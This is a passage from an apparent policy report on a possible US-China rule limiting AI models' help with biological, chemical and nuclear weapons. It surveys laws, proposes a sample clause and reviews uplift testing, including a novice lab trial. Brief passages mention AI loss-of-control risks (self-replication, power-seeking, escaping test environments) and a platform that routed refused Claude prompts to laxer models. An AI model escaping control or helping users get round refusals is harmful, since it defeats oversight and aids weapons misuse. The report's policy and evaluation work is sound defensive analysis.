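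This is essentially the scenario that worries American officials, in which a model helps a non-state actor make weapons. The overlap suggests that Beijing could easily accept a statement of the problem. But the framework is guidance. It sets no required refusal rate and no penalty, and a developer who ignored the passage on weapons would not be breaking a law.

The framework also covers loss of control, including the risk that advanced AI might obtain resources, replicate itself and seek power, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Chinese policy has since moved faster on controllability than on AI answers that could help people make weapons. In May 2026, three government bodies required developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behavior. China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which would carry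 more legal weight than GB/T 45654. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes both measures.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, also signed voluntary safety commitments from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China. The commitments include testing models with red teams.

### China's laws and draft rules of 2026

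China has no unified AI law, according to Caixin Global (2025), but legislators have added an article on AI to the country's Cybersecurity Law. The amended law came into force on 1 January 2026. The new article mostly promises state support for AI research, training data and computing power, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), although Caixin Global adds that it also covers ethics and risk monitoring. The article does not mention weapons.

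The same amendment raised the maximum fine for cybersecurity failures to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for operators of critical infrastructure. Other network operators can be fined up to 2 million yuan. The fines are for failures such as a large data leak, so it isn't clear that they would apply to a chatbot that explained how to make a toxin.

Another set of rules, in force since July, covers chatbots that imitate human companions. People's Daily Online's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) describes bans on encouraging suicide and on manipulating users emotionally. These bans show that Chinese regulators will prohibit specific outputs they consider harmful enough, though the rules have little to do with weapons.

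The closest China has come to a rule on frontier models is a draft on exports. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them related to AI. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, explains that companies would need a licence to export a frontier model's weights if the model met any one of three criteria:

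- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- Its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs.
- It ranks in the top ten of a leaderboard for qualities such as intelligence or usage.

The draft would also ban the export of AI that is very good at producing malicious code, evading cyber defenses, escaping from test environments or copying itself. None of the four AI bans that Colville lists covers help with CBRN weapons, so a model that is very good at teaching weapons chemistry could still qualify for a licence.

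The ministries' exemptions could leave much of the open-weight trade unaffected. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that open-source technology that is already public would fall outside the controls, and that new open-source exports could get automatic licences. For now, exporters only have to register. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that no earlier revision of the list came with an interim registration system, and suggests that Beijing is gathering data before it decides what to license.

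Developers seem to have reacted before the ministries finalized the draft. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their newest models, and that Alibaba released its latest flagship without weights. Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons for keeping the weights private. But if the draft did cause most of these changes, Beijing can change what its developers release without passing a law, and could probably do the same for biology. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in Hong Kong in November that models' biological abilities would "soon" be strong enough to do harm.

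### American federal policy

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls on the government to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including CBRN weapons and explosives. It also calls for federally funded researchers to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. This safeguard against biological weapons applies to laboratories and their suppliers, not to AI developers. The Wire China notes that the plan strongly endorses open models.

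*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is narrower. It told officials to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The voluntary access, which lasts up to 30 days, applies only to covered models and comes before their developers release them to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the section containing these provisions authorizes mandatory licensing.

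The order does not mention CBRN weapons. If a model could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking, the benchmark would give the government no reason to designate it. Officials could still test such a model under other arrangements, but the order does not call for this.

The secret benchmark would also be awkward in a common standard, because Chinese developers could not find out the American cyber threshold, even though China's pass marks are public. There are good reasons to keep dangerous test questions secret, but the two governments would at least have to tell each other what counts as passing.

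On 29 September 2026, Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. It does not set a standard for limiting AI help with making weapons, though it might make the companies easier to audit against a later one.

### California and New York

The most useful American text for a weapons rule is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The ways a model could do this include giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon and evading the control of its developer or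 user. The law therefore covers both subjects that the US and Chinese governments have discussed.

The definition excludes information that is available in much the same form from sources other than AI models. This exclusion covers a model that repeats a textbook, but it could be hard to apply when a model combines scattered public facts into something more useful than any single source.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require models to refuse any particular request, and each developer sets its own capability thresholds. A developer could therefore comply by publishing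 a weak plan and following it, although outsiders could then criticise the plan.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from causes that included CBRN weapons. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

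Both laws could lose force if Congress overrides them. Pillsbury (2026) reported that a bipartisan draft from around the time of the June order would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily preempt certain state laws. A federal law could also improve matters, but only if it included a rule on weapons, which would then apply nationwide.

### Europe's code as a possible common text

The United States and China could avoid arguing over whose standard to adopt by using a third party's. The obvious candidate is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. It helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which applies to any company that sells models in Europe, including American and Chinese companies.

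The code's safety chapter lists CBRN weapons and loss of control among the risks that developers of the most powerful models must always assess. For weapons, they must consider whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increases the harm they could do. This test is close to the idea of uplift, and it suits a weapons rule better than China's list of banned subjects because it depends on what a model's answer enables a person to do. But the code sets no common level of acceptable risk, so each developer chooses its own and has to justify it.

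The European Commission's August 2025 list of signatories to its code of practice for general-purpose AI included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. No major Chinese developer was on the list. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the AI Act, so the code also influences companies that have not signed it.

The European code is a promising source of definitions, but the two governments probably wouldn't sign it, given Trump's hostility to "globalist" rules and Beijing's preference for the United Nations. Negotiators would do better to borrow its wording quietly than to announce that they were adopting it.

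### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who is bound | Weapons named? | Numerical test of answers? | Downloadable models covered? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: Interim Measures (2023) | Providers serving the public in mainland China | No | No | Only as part of a public service | Correction orders, suspension of service, or penalties under other laws |
| China: GB/T 45654 (2025) | The same providers, through filing | No | Yes: 95%, 5% and 90% | Only as part of a public service | None of its own |
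| China: Framework 2.0 (2025) | Nobody | Nuclear, biological, chemical, missile | No | Yes, as a source of risk | None |
| China: amended Cybersecurity Law (2026) | Network operators | No | No | No specific rule | Up to 10 million yuan, for cybersecurity failures |
| China: draft export controls (2026) | Exporters | Not in the AI bans | No, but thresholds for size and computing power | Yes, with exemptions | Registration only so far |
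| US: order of 2 June 2026 | Nobody; developers may volunteer | No | No; classified cyber benchmark | No specific rule | None |
| California: SB 53 | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | CBRN | No | Yes | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York: RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | CBRN | No | Yes | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU: code of practice | Signatories | CBRN | No | Yes, for the most powerful models | None of its own; fines under the AI Act |

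As the table shows, China does have guardrails on AI. A Chinese company has to test a public chatbot and file it with regulators, who can suspend the service. An American company faces no equivalent federal requirement before launching one. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls China's AI regulations the most extensive and detailed in the world.

No binding rule in the table, Chinese or American, requires testing whether a model would help someone make a CBRN weapon, so each government has little basis here for lecturing the other. Sheehan adds that without information about the other side's safeguards, leaders in both countries will assume there are none.

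He also recounts how Chinese regulators built their system to protect their control of online information, and later used the same tools to regulate companion chatbots, agents and the labelling of AI-generated content. Adding rules on help with making weapons would extend existing practice, but it would need different expertise, because an official who can recognise a banned political opinion can't necessarily tell whether an answer about a virus is dangerous.

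### Where the rules overlap

Official texts from both countries treat nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a risk from AI, and China's framework describes the same kind of misuse by terrorists that American policy tries to prevent. American and European texts also include radiological weapons, which combine radioactive material with a means of spreading it, while China's framework also includes missiles. Negotiators could start with the three categories that all of these texts include and discuss the others later.

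California's law and China's draft export controls both use 10<sup>26</sup> training operations to identify a frontier model. California uses the threshold to require safety plans, and China would use it to license exports. It is a crude measure, because a developer can make a smaller model dangerous by training it on the right data. Even so, a common rule could use it to decide which models need testing first, and neither side would have to accept a number that the other had invented for that rule.

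### What a common rule would have to add

The most important missing requirement is a binding test of how models answer weapons questions. China scores refusals, and California and the EU define the danger, but nobody has combined the two. A simple test would keep China's limits on refusals of both harmful and harmless questions, score weapons questions separately, and draw the harmless questions from ordinary chemistry, biology and physics. Even a 95 percent pass mark might be too low for weapons, since a patient user can try many questions.

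Another gap is that China's Interim Measures, which protect the public in mainland China, do not require tests for models offered only abroad. An American who downloads a Chinese model benefits from whatever refusals its developer trained into it, but no Chinese regulator has to check that those refusals work in English or cover weapons. The draft export controls could close this gap if Beijing required a weapons test for a licence, but automatic licences for open-source models would let those models skip the test.

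Two states have the American rules closest to a weapons standard, but the federal government, which would negotiate with Beijing, has none that are comparable. Bessent could promise to test whether models can help make biological weapons, but under the current order a developer could decline to take part. To make a matching commitment to China, the administration would need either a new law from Congress or a voluntary agreement signed by every leading American developer.

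## Defining the outputs to restrict

A rule against AI models helping people make weapons has to define the forbidden answers precisely enough that testers in Shanghai and San Francisco would classify an answer the same way. Both governments have already promised not to help others get biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and negotiators could reuse the wording of those promises.

### What existing law already forbids

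The United States and China belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) adds duties concerning *non-state actors*, meaning people and organizations that do not act for a government.

| Text | Operative words | Who must not get the help |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article III | "assist, encourage, or induce" | Any state, group of states or international organization |
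| Biological Weapons Convention, Article IV | "prohibit and prevent" | Nobody in particular; each country must stop weapons work under its jurisdiction |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article I | "assist, encourage or induce, in any way" | Anyone |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article I | "assist, encourage, or induce" | Any non-nuclear-weapon state |
| Resolution 1540, paragraph 1 | "any form of support" | Non-state actors that try to get these weapons |
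| Resolution 1540, paragraph 2 | "assist or finance" | The same |

A chatbot's answer to a private user fits some of these provisions much better than others. It fits Article III of the biological convention badly, because the article's ban on assistance covers only help to states and international organizations. The article also forbids transfers "to any recipient whatsoever", but only of agents, toxins, weapons, equipment and means of delivery, and an answer is hard to fit into that list. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, describes the article more broadly, as a promise not to help "anyone". A government could adopt the broad reading, but it could not assume that the other side had done so.

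Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires the United States to prevent someone in Ohio from building a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, and limiting the chatbot is one way to do so. If the builder lives in a third country, Article IV probably doesn't apply, even when the model runs on servers in California.

The chemical convention is the best fit of the three treaties. It covers help to "anyone", and its Article VII requires each country to forbid its own people and companies from doing what the convention forbids governments to do. The nuclear treaty is the worst fit. Its text, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, forbids transferring a nuclear weapon to anyone, but it forbids assistance only to states that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so the ban on assistance does not cover terrorist groups.

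Resolution 1540 was meant to close gaps of this kind. According to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, the Security Council's five permanent members, including the United States and China, debated an American draft for months before showing it to anyone else. The Council then adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which makes it binding, as Chatham House explains in a legal briefing.

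The resolution defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State". This covers AI companies as well as terrorists. The resolution therefore already requires both governments to have laws that stop AI companies from helping anyone make these weapons.

But the resolution lists "assist" next to taking part "as an accomplice", which suggests that the helper knows what is going on. A company that sold weapons advice would break a law based on the resolution, but it probably wouldn't if a stranger tricked its model into giving the advice. The second case is the one that worries people about chatbots. A new rule would add a duty to take precautions against help the company didn't mean to give.

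Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, points out that the resolution's operative parts name the weapons, without using the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" or depending on a definition of "terrorist". A US-China rule should take the same approach, because the two governments have long disagreed about which groups are terrorists and a chatbot cannot know whether a user is a terrorist.

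### The scientists' red line

Scientists from both countries proposed a short weapons rule for AI in March 2024, at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series for Chinese and Western researchers. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that no AI system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. It would also require developers to show that their models would not cross this line, instead of requiring regulators to prove that they had.

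The signatories listed in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* include Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm". That account is on the website of the research group FAR.AI, which also hosts the list of signatories, so it is a sympathetic source. It is also much easier for officials to express enthusiasm in a meeting than to sign an agreement.

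As a statement of purpose, the red line is good. As law it would run into trouble over three words:

- "Design" leaves out making or buying a nuclear weapon, which are the harder steps for most groups.
- "Violate" is awkward because only governments are parties to the conventions, so strictly speaking a private person can't violate them.
- "Actors" includes governments, so a model that helped an American or Chinese nuclear weapons laboratory would cross the line.

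### Topics, assistance or uplift

The simplest rule would ban topics. A model would refuse to discuss listed agents or weapons at all, and testers would rarely disagree about whether it had refused. Developers could build filters quickly, and Chinese companies are used to working from lists of prohibited content. But a topic ban would also block nurses, farmers, chemistry students and anyone else with an ordinary reason to ask, and it would miss dangerous questions that don't use the listed words. Anyone who read a complete list would also learn which subjects the two governments fear most.

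A second approach would ban *operational assistance*, meaning help specific enough for someone to act on while making, getting or using a weapon. This is close to the treaties' word "assist", and it would still let the model explain how a disease spreads or why governments banned a weapon. But testers would have to judge each answer, and they will sometimes disagree. A user can also split one dangerous request into twenty that look harmless, so the rule would have to apply to a whole conversation, and perhaps to all requests from one account over several weeks.

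The third approach would cap the *uplift* a model may give, which is how much it raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Uplift is the main concern, and the Beijing red line uses it. But it depends on the user as well as the model, so it can't be measured from a single answer and requires experiments with people.

A cap on how much help a model adds also depends on what the model is compared with. If the comparison includes every other tool on the internet, one careless release would loosen the rule for everybody. Suppose a Chinese open-weight model starts giving help that American models withhold. The American models would then add almost nothing, and their developers could drop their own safeguards and still comply. California's law avoids much of this problem by comparing a model with sources other than AI models, and a joint rule should do the same.

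The three approaches can work together. Measurements of uplift can be used to identify which models need safeguards, a list of topics can define what a filter checks for, and the rule itself can forbid operational assistance. A reasonable working draft of the rule is that a model must not give unvetted users operational assistance with a weapon.

### Which weapons to include

There is a strong case for starting with biology, because an engineered disease could reach both countries from anywhere and specialists on both sides already support safeguards. The *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, calls for technical guardrails on AI used in biology and for cooperation to stop non-state actors from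 misusing the science.

Other proposals group the weapons differently. Brookings, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University run an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI and security, and several participants published essays on misuse. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan proposed common limits on cyber, chemical and biological outputs. Qi Haotian, from the Chinese delegation, suggested that each country could begin with guardrails for chemical and biological outputs alone. In *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) treat nuclear and biological weapons together. The principles, which came out of a conference of more than 100 experts, call for developers to check before release whether a model lowers the practical barriers to either kind of weapon.

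Nuclear weapons are probably the least urgent for a rule on answers, because governments guard the materials and nobody can build a bomb without them. Zheng Lefeng, another Chinese participant in the Brookings dialogue, lists control of materials as one of the things that have kept private groups from getting such weapons. Nuclear answers are also difficult to test jointly, because much of the dangerous knowledge is secret and neither government will show the other which facts it most wants to hide.

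The text should still cover nuclear weapons. A developer that already filters biology questions can filter nuclear ones with little extra work, and a rule that named only biological weapons might seem to permit help with other kinds. The clause can name biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, as Resolution 1540 does, while the joint tests start with biology and then add chemistry.

The shared limits should not cover conventional weapons. Both countries make and export them legally, and a model that refused to discuss explosives or firearms would fail miners, hunters and novelists. Each country can restrict dangerous answers about them under its own law. The strongest case for an exception is explosives, since American officials already list them with CBRN weapons among the risks of AI. But adding them would multiply the borderline cases, and a bombing in one country threatens the other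 much less than an epidemic does.

#### Cyberattack tools

It is harder to say whether cyberattack tools belong in the rule. Chan would include them, and the threat may be closer than the biological one. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports a warning that people with minimal technical skill will get some state-level hacking abilities within a year. The scientists who signed the warning think biological misuse is "not far behind".

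Cyber outputs are also more directly dangerous. Working attack code can do damage minutes after a model writes it, whereas a person with weapons advice still has to find materials and do difficult laboratory work.

However, people who defend computer networks need to find flaws and test attacks every day, so harmless and harmful requests look almost identical. The two governments also hack each other, and each would suspect the other of writing the rule around its own operations. The Beijing scientists put cyberattacks under a separate red line, about systems that carry out serious attacks on their own. The World Economic Forum (2025) similarly distinguishes harmful uses of AI by people from harmful behavior by the AI itself. On balance, cyber tools need a separate agreement, because a long argument about hacking could hold up a rule on pathogens.

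### Models that design biology

Some models that could help someone make biological weapons are not chatbots. *Biological design tools*, which scientists use to look for new medicines, produce things such as protein structures or genetic sequences. A rule about "answers" or "conversations" might not cover them, so the draft should say "outputs".

Sources disagree about how dangerous these tools are. Goldsmith, in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, writes that they apparently can't yet produce or modify pathogens that would be dangerous at scale. Chan considers some of them especially high-risk. Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the report of that name, reports that 23 percent of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse. But "potential for misuse" is a low standard, and a regulator can't tell from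 this figure how many of the tools would help anyone make a weapon.

Including design tools takes more than a change of wording. A request to a chatbot often reveals that the user wants a weapon, but a design tool may receive only a sequence and a target, so training it to refuse makes little sense. Many such tools also come from universities and small companies and need far less computing power than a frontier model, so a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations would miss them.

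For these tools, the practical safeguards are checking who uses the most capable ones and screening what people order afterwards. The NTI and CACDA statement calls for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and the customers who place them. This screening would catch some dangerous designs, whichever model produced them. A frontier model can also operate a design tool for a beginner, in which case the ordinary rule should apply to the frontier model.

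### How researchers keep access

Vaccine developers, doctors and defense scientists sometimes need the help that the rule would deny to strangers. Specialists call such knowledge *dual-use* because it can protect people or harm them. The biological convention bases its limits on purpose, and allows agents in types and quantities that have a "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful" justification. The nuclear treaty also protects research for peaceful purposes. Resolution 1540's preamble says that countries should not use peaceful goals "as a cover for proliferation".

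A treaty can rely on purpose because officials can inspect a laboratory, its budget and its staff. A model usually has only the user's word to go on, and anyone can claim to be working on a vaccine. The exception therefore has to depend on evidence from outside the conversation. A hospital or institute could apply for access on behalf of its staff, name someone responsible for them and agree to let the developer keep records of sensitive requests. Approved accounts would then get more detailed help within their field than the general science available to ordinary accounts. Even approved users need limits, since a trained insider is more dangerous than a beginner.

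It is unclear who would approve which researchers. Developers in each country would hesitate to trust a list of institutes from the other country's government. The simplest solution is for each country to vet its own researchers, without requiring developers to serve the other country's. That would be enough for a weapons rule but would not help joint research. NTI and CACDA also want experts from both countries to write common standards for overseeing dual-use research, which would give the two lists a shared basis.

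Researchers in poorer countries could lose the most. Qi warns that restrictions can raise barriers for late-developing economies, and a good laboratory might lose access only because its country has no vetting system. Developers could accept approvals from an international scientific body for such laboratories.

### Why the two militaries would be exempt

The two governments almost certainly would not agree to a rule that covered their own weapons work. Both countries keep nuclear arsenals, so their weapons laboratories routinely do work that the draft forbids. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes how both also see AI as a source of military advantage, from analyzing intelligence to choosing targets. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely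 for the foreseeable future". Zheng would aim cooperation at non-state actors and not restrict the two countries' own AI development.

The exemption would cover different work depending on the weapon. Both governments have promised never to make biological or chemical weapons, so their only lawful military work in those fields is defensive, such as developing vaccines, detectors and protective clothing. For nuclear weapons, the exemption would cover work on the weapons themselves. Because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, neither side could easily confirm that the other's exempt biological work was defensive.

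The exemption could borrow its wording from Resolution 1540, which defines a non-state actor as a person or entity not acting under the "lawful authority" of "any State". That wording is slightly too broad, because a scientist in a third country's secret nuclear program could claim to act for a state, and the nuclear treaty forbids helping such a program. The new rule should exempt only the two governments' own programs. It should also say, as Resolution 1540 does, that existing treaties still apply, or someone will read the exemption as permission to make a nerve agent.

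Even with the exemption, the rule would cover every public chatbot, and so would apply to everyone without the backing of a state laboratory. In September the Chinese account of the Washington summit included a promise to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to War on the Rocks, and the narrow rule would be a specific way to carry that out. The rule would not make either country safer from the other's weapons, and it would do little about a stolen military model unless both governments promised to keep exempt models off public services and guard them properly.

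### Five requests under the draft

The working draft forbids operational assistance to users whom nobody has vetted. The table applies it to five kinds of request.

| Request | Result for an ordinary user | Where two reviewers could disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook science | Answer | How many general questions in a row add up to a plan |
| History of an attack in the news | Answer | Whether explaining why an attack failed is history or advice |
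| Laboratory safety | Answer | Whether safety advice makes dangerous work possible outside a proper laboratory |
| Troubleshooting a dangerous process | Refuse the specific fix and offer general safety advice | Whether the process has a common civilian use |
| Planning acquisition | Refuse help with getting around controls, but explain the law | Whether a compliance officer may ask how people evade the checks |

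Troubleshooting causes the most difficulty. A user might describe a process that has gone wrong and ask what to change. One reviewer would allow the answer because every fact in it appears in published papers, the process has industrial uses, and the user has said nothing about harming anyone. Another would refuse because a beginner could spend months on those papers without working out which fact solved the problem. Both reviewers are applying the draft honestly, but they disagree about whether "assistance" covers only supplying new information or also identifying which published fact solves the user's problem.

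A small disagreement of this kind could decide whether a model passes. Suppose a test contains 500 requests that the first country's reviewers say a model must refuse. The second country's reviewers agree about 470 but would allow the other 30, all about troubleshooting. A model that follows the second country's judgment perfectly refuses 94 percent of the requests. It fails in the first country if the pass mark is 95 percent, as in China's standard, even though its developer was not careless.

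Adding examples would help more than lengthening the definition. Reviewers from both countries could sort a few hundred harmless practice requests, compare their results and write down the reason for each disagreement. They would be judging the requests, so they would not have to exchange dangerous answers.

### A sample clause

A clause that follows these choices might read:

> Each party shall require developers under its jurisdiction to take effective measures to prevent their AI models from giving operational assistance that would materially increase any person's ability to develop, produce, acquire or use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons beyond what sources other than AI models would allow. Assistance includes text, code and biological designs. This clause does not apply to either party's own government programs, or to medical, safety and defensive research by users a party has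 vetted. It does not permit anything that existing treaties prohibit.

The weakest term is "materially". Suppose a model raises a beginner's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, and an expert's from 10 to 11 percent. A developer who looks at relative increases would worry more about the beginner, whose chance has doubled, while one who looks at percentage points would worry more about the expert, whose chance has risen by a full point. The choice is harder still because there are many more beginners than experts. Both governments could sign the clause in good faith and still hold their developers to quite different standards, unless they also agreed on whom to test and how large an increase is too large.

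## Testing models against the definition

Testing a model against the sample clause has to establish whether the model could give someone material help with a weapon, and whether it withholds that help from unvetted users. A model that knows very little biology may be harmless even if it answers every question. A very capable model may be safe to offer to the public, but only if it keeps refusing users who are determined to get that help.

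Testers can check a model against the definition in three ways. Knowledge tests show what the model can do, and refusal tests show what it does when asked for forbidden help. Trials with people show whether anyone gets further with the model than without it, which is what "materially" in the clause refers to. Trials are slow and expensive, so there are few of them, and developers and governments mostly rely on the other two methods.

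### Knowledge tests and refusal tests

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) asks about laboratory methods and how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, and left out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses only the 107 of the test's 279 questions that don't need images. Human experts got 21.1 percent of those right, and Beam was among the highest-scoring models.

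On a test of 107 questions, a score of 50% would have a margin of error of more than nine percentage points either way. A five-point gap between an American and a Chinese model would therefore be weak evidence of a real difference between them.

A high score shows that a model can troubleshoot, which was the hardest of the five requests to classify under the draft rule. It doesn't show that a beginner would know what to ask or could carry out the advice in a laboratory. Low scores are more useful to a regulator, because a model with little knowledge of virology probably can't help much, and its developer could skip the more expensive tests. But a model may also score badly because it refuses the questions, and someone who gets past the refusals can still use its knowledge, so testers need a version without safeguards.

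In a refusal test, testers send forbidden requests and count how many the model declines. *BioTIER* (2026) is one such benchmark for biology. The score depends on which requests and tricks the testers thought of, and a model can get a perfect score by refusing questions it couldn't have answered anyway.

Refusals by one model also don't stop a user from asking another. Anthropic found an AI platform that gave people access to Claude despite the company's regional restrictions. When Claude rejected a prompt, the platform sent it to models with more permissive safeguards, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (2026). This is the "one lax model is enough" case from the two-country model, and testing Claude alone would not have revealed it.

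### A trial with 153 beginners

The largest public trial of whether chatbots help beginners in a biology laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without chatbots and 77 to use both. The second group could use the best models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI then offered, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the safety filters off. GPT-5 became available to them in August.

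The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks. Together the tasks resembled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, but they used harmless materials and did not yield a dangerous product. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

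The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). Chance could easily explain the difference (P = 0.759).

The chatbot group did better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of those differences was statistically significant either. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with chatbots and 55.3 percent without, and the chatbot group succeeded about six days sooner. People with chatbots also tended to get further through each procedure. Assembling DNA went less well, because the models often suggested the wrong sequences and supplies. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

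After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues decided to pool the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that a person with a chatbot was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The chatbots may therefore have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their success rate. The estimated probability of at least some benefit was 85.5 percent. The pooled analysis uses more of the data than the main outcome does, but it deserves less weight than an analysis planned in advance.

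#### Why the trial does not settle the question

The trial by Hong and colleagues was too small for the completion rates it produced. They had planned for rates of about 19 percent without chatbots and 40 percent with them. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. A new trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

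The models in the trial are also old. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, Anthropic says that Opus 4, one of those models, could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biology, and that its newer models can handle far more complex scientific work. This is a company's account of its own products, but it matches the trial's result for the older models and is a reason not to apply that result to the newer ones.

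The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more from chatbots than complete beginners do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. It also cites a 2026 study of biosecurity tasks done entirely on a computer, in which beginners with a chatbot were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. Chatbots seem to help much more with planning and analysis than with laboratory work.

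But the trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project.

AI companies paid for part of the trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. The other funders were Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, and the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The companies benefit from a reassuring result, but the researchers made the result hard to bias by registering the main outcome in advance and judging samples blind.

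#### Measuring very small chances

In the earlier example, a beginner's chance of success rises from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. Detecting that rise would take a trial with about 18,500 people in each group, which is far too many to be practical. Testers therefore have to measure progress on parts of the work and infer the rest.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) shows how such an inference could work. It divides a biological attack into six stages and multiplies the chances of completing each stage to get the chance of completing them all. If a model raised the chance at every stage by a factor of 1.4, the overall chance would rise by a factor of 1.4<sup>6</sup>, or about 7.5.

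The Hong trial shows the risk of doing this carelessly. Its estimated benefit was 1.42 for one typical task but only 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, so the gains did not multiply. Anterola and colleagues also note that existing tests mostly cover the stages where lack of information is the obstacle. The later, more physical stages have no agreed tests for AI. They conclude that there is too little evidence on biology to support a numerical limit.

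### The thresholds developers set

Developers have still had to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. Anterola and colleagues compare the capability thresholds of three American companies. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the closest Chinese equivalent to these thresholds, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It is separate from the Chinese government's AI Safety Governance Framework.

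| Threshold | What crosses it | Developer's or tester's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | Significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons that could be catastrophic | Anthropic provisionally applied it to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and kept it for Opus 4.7 |
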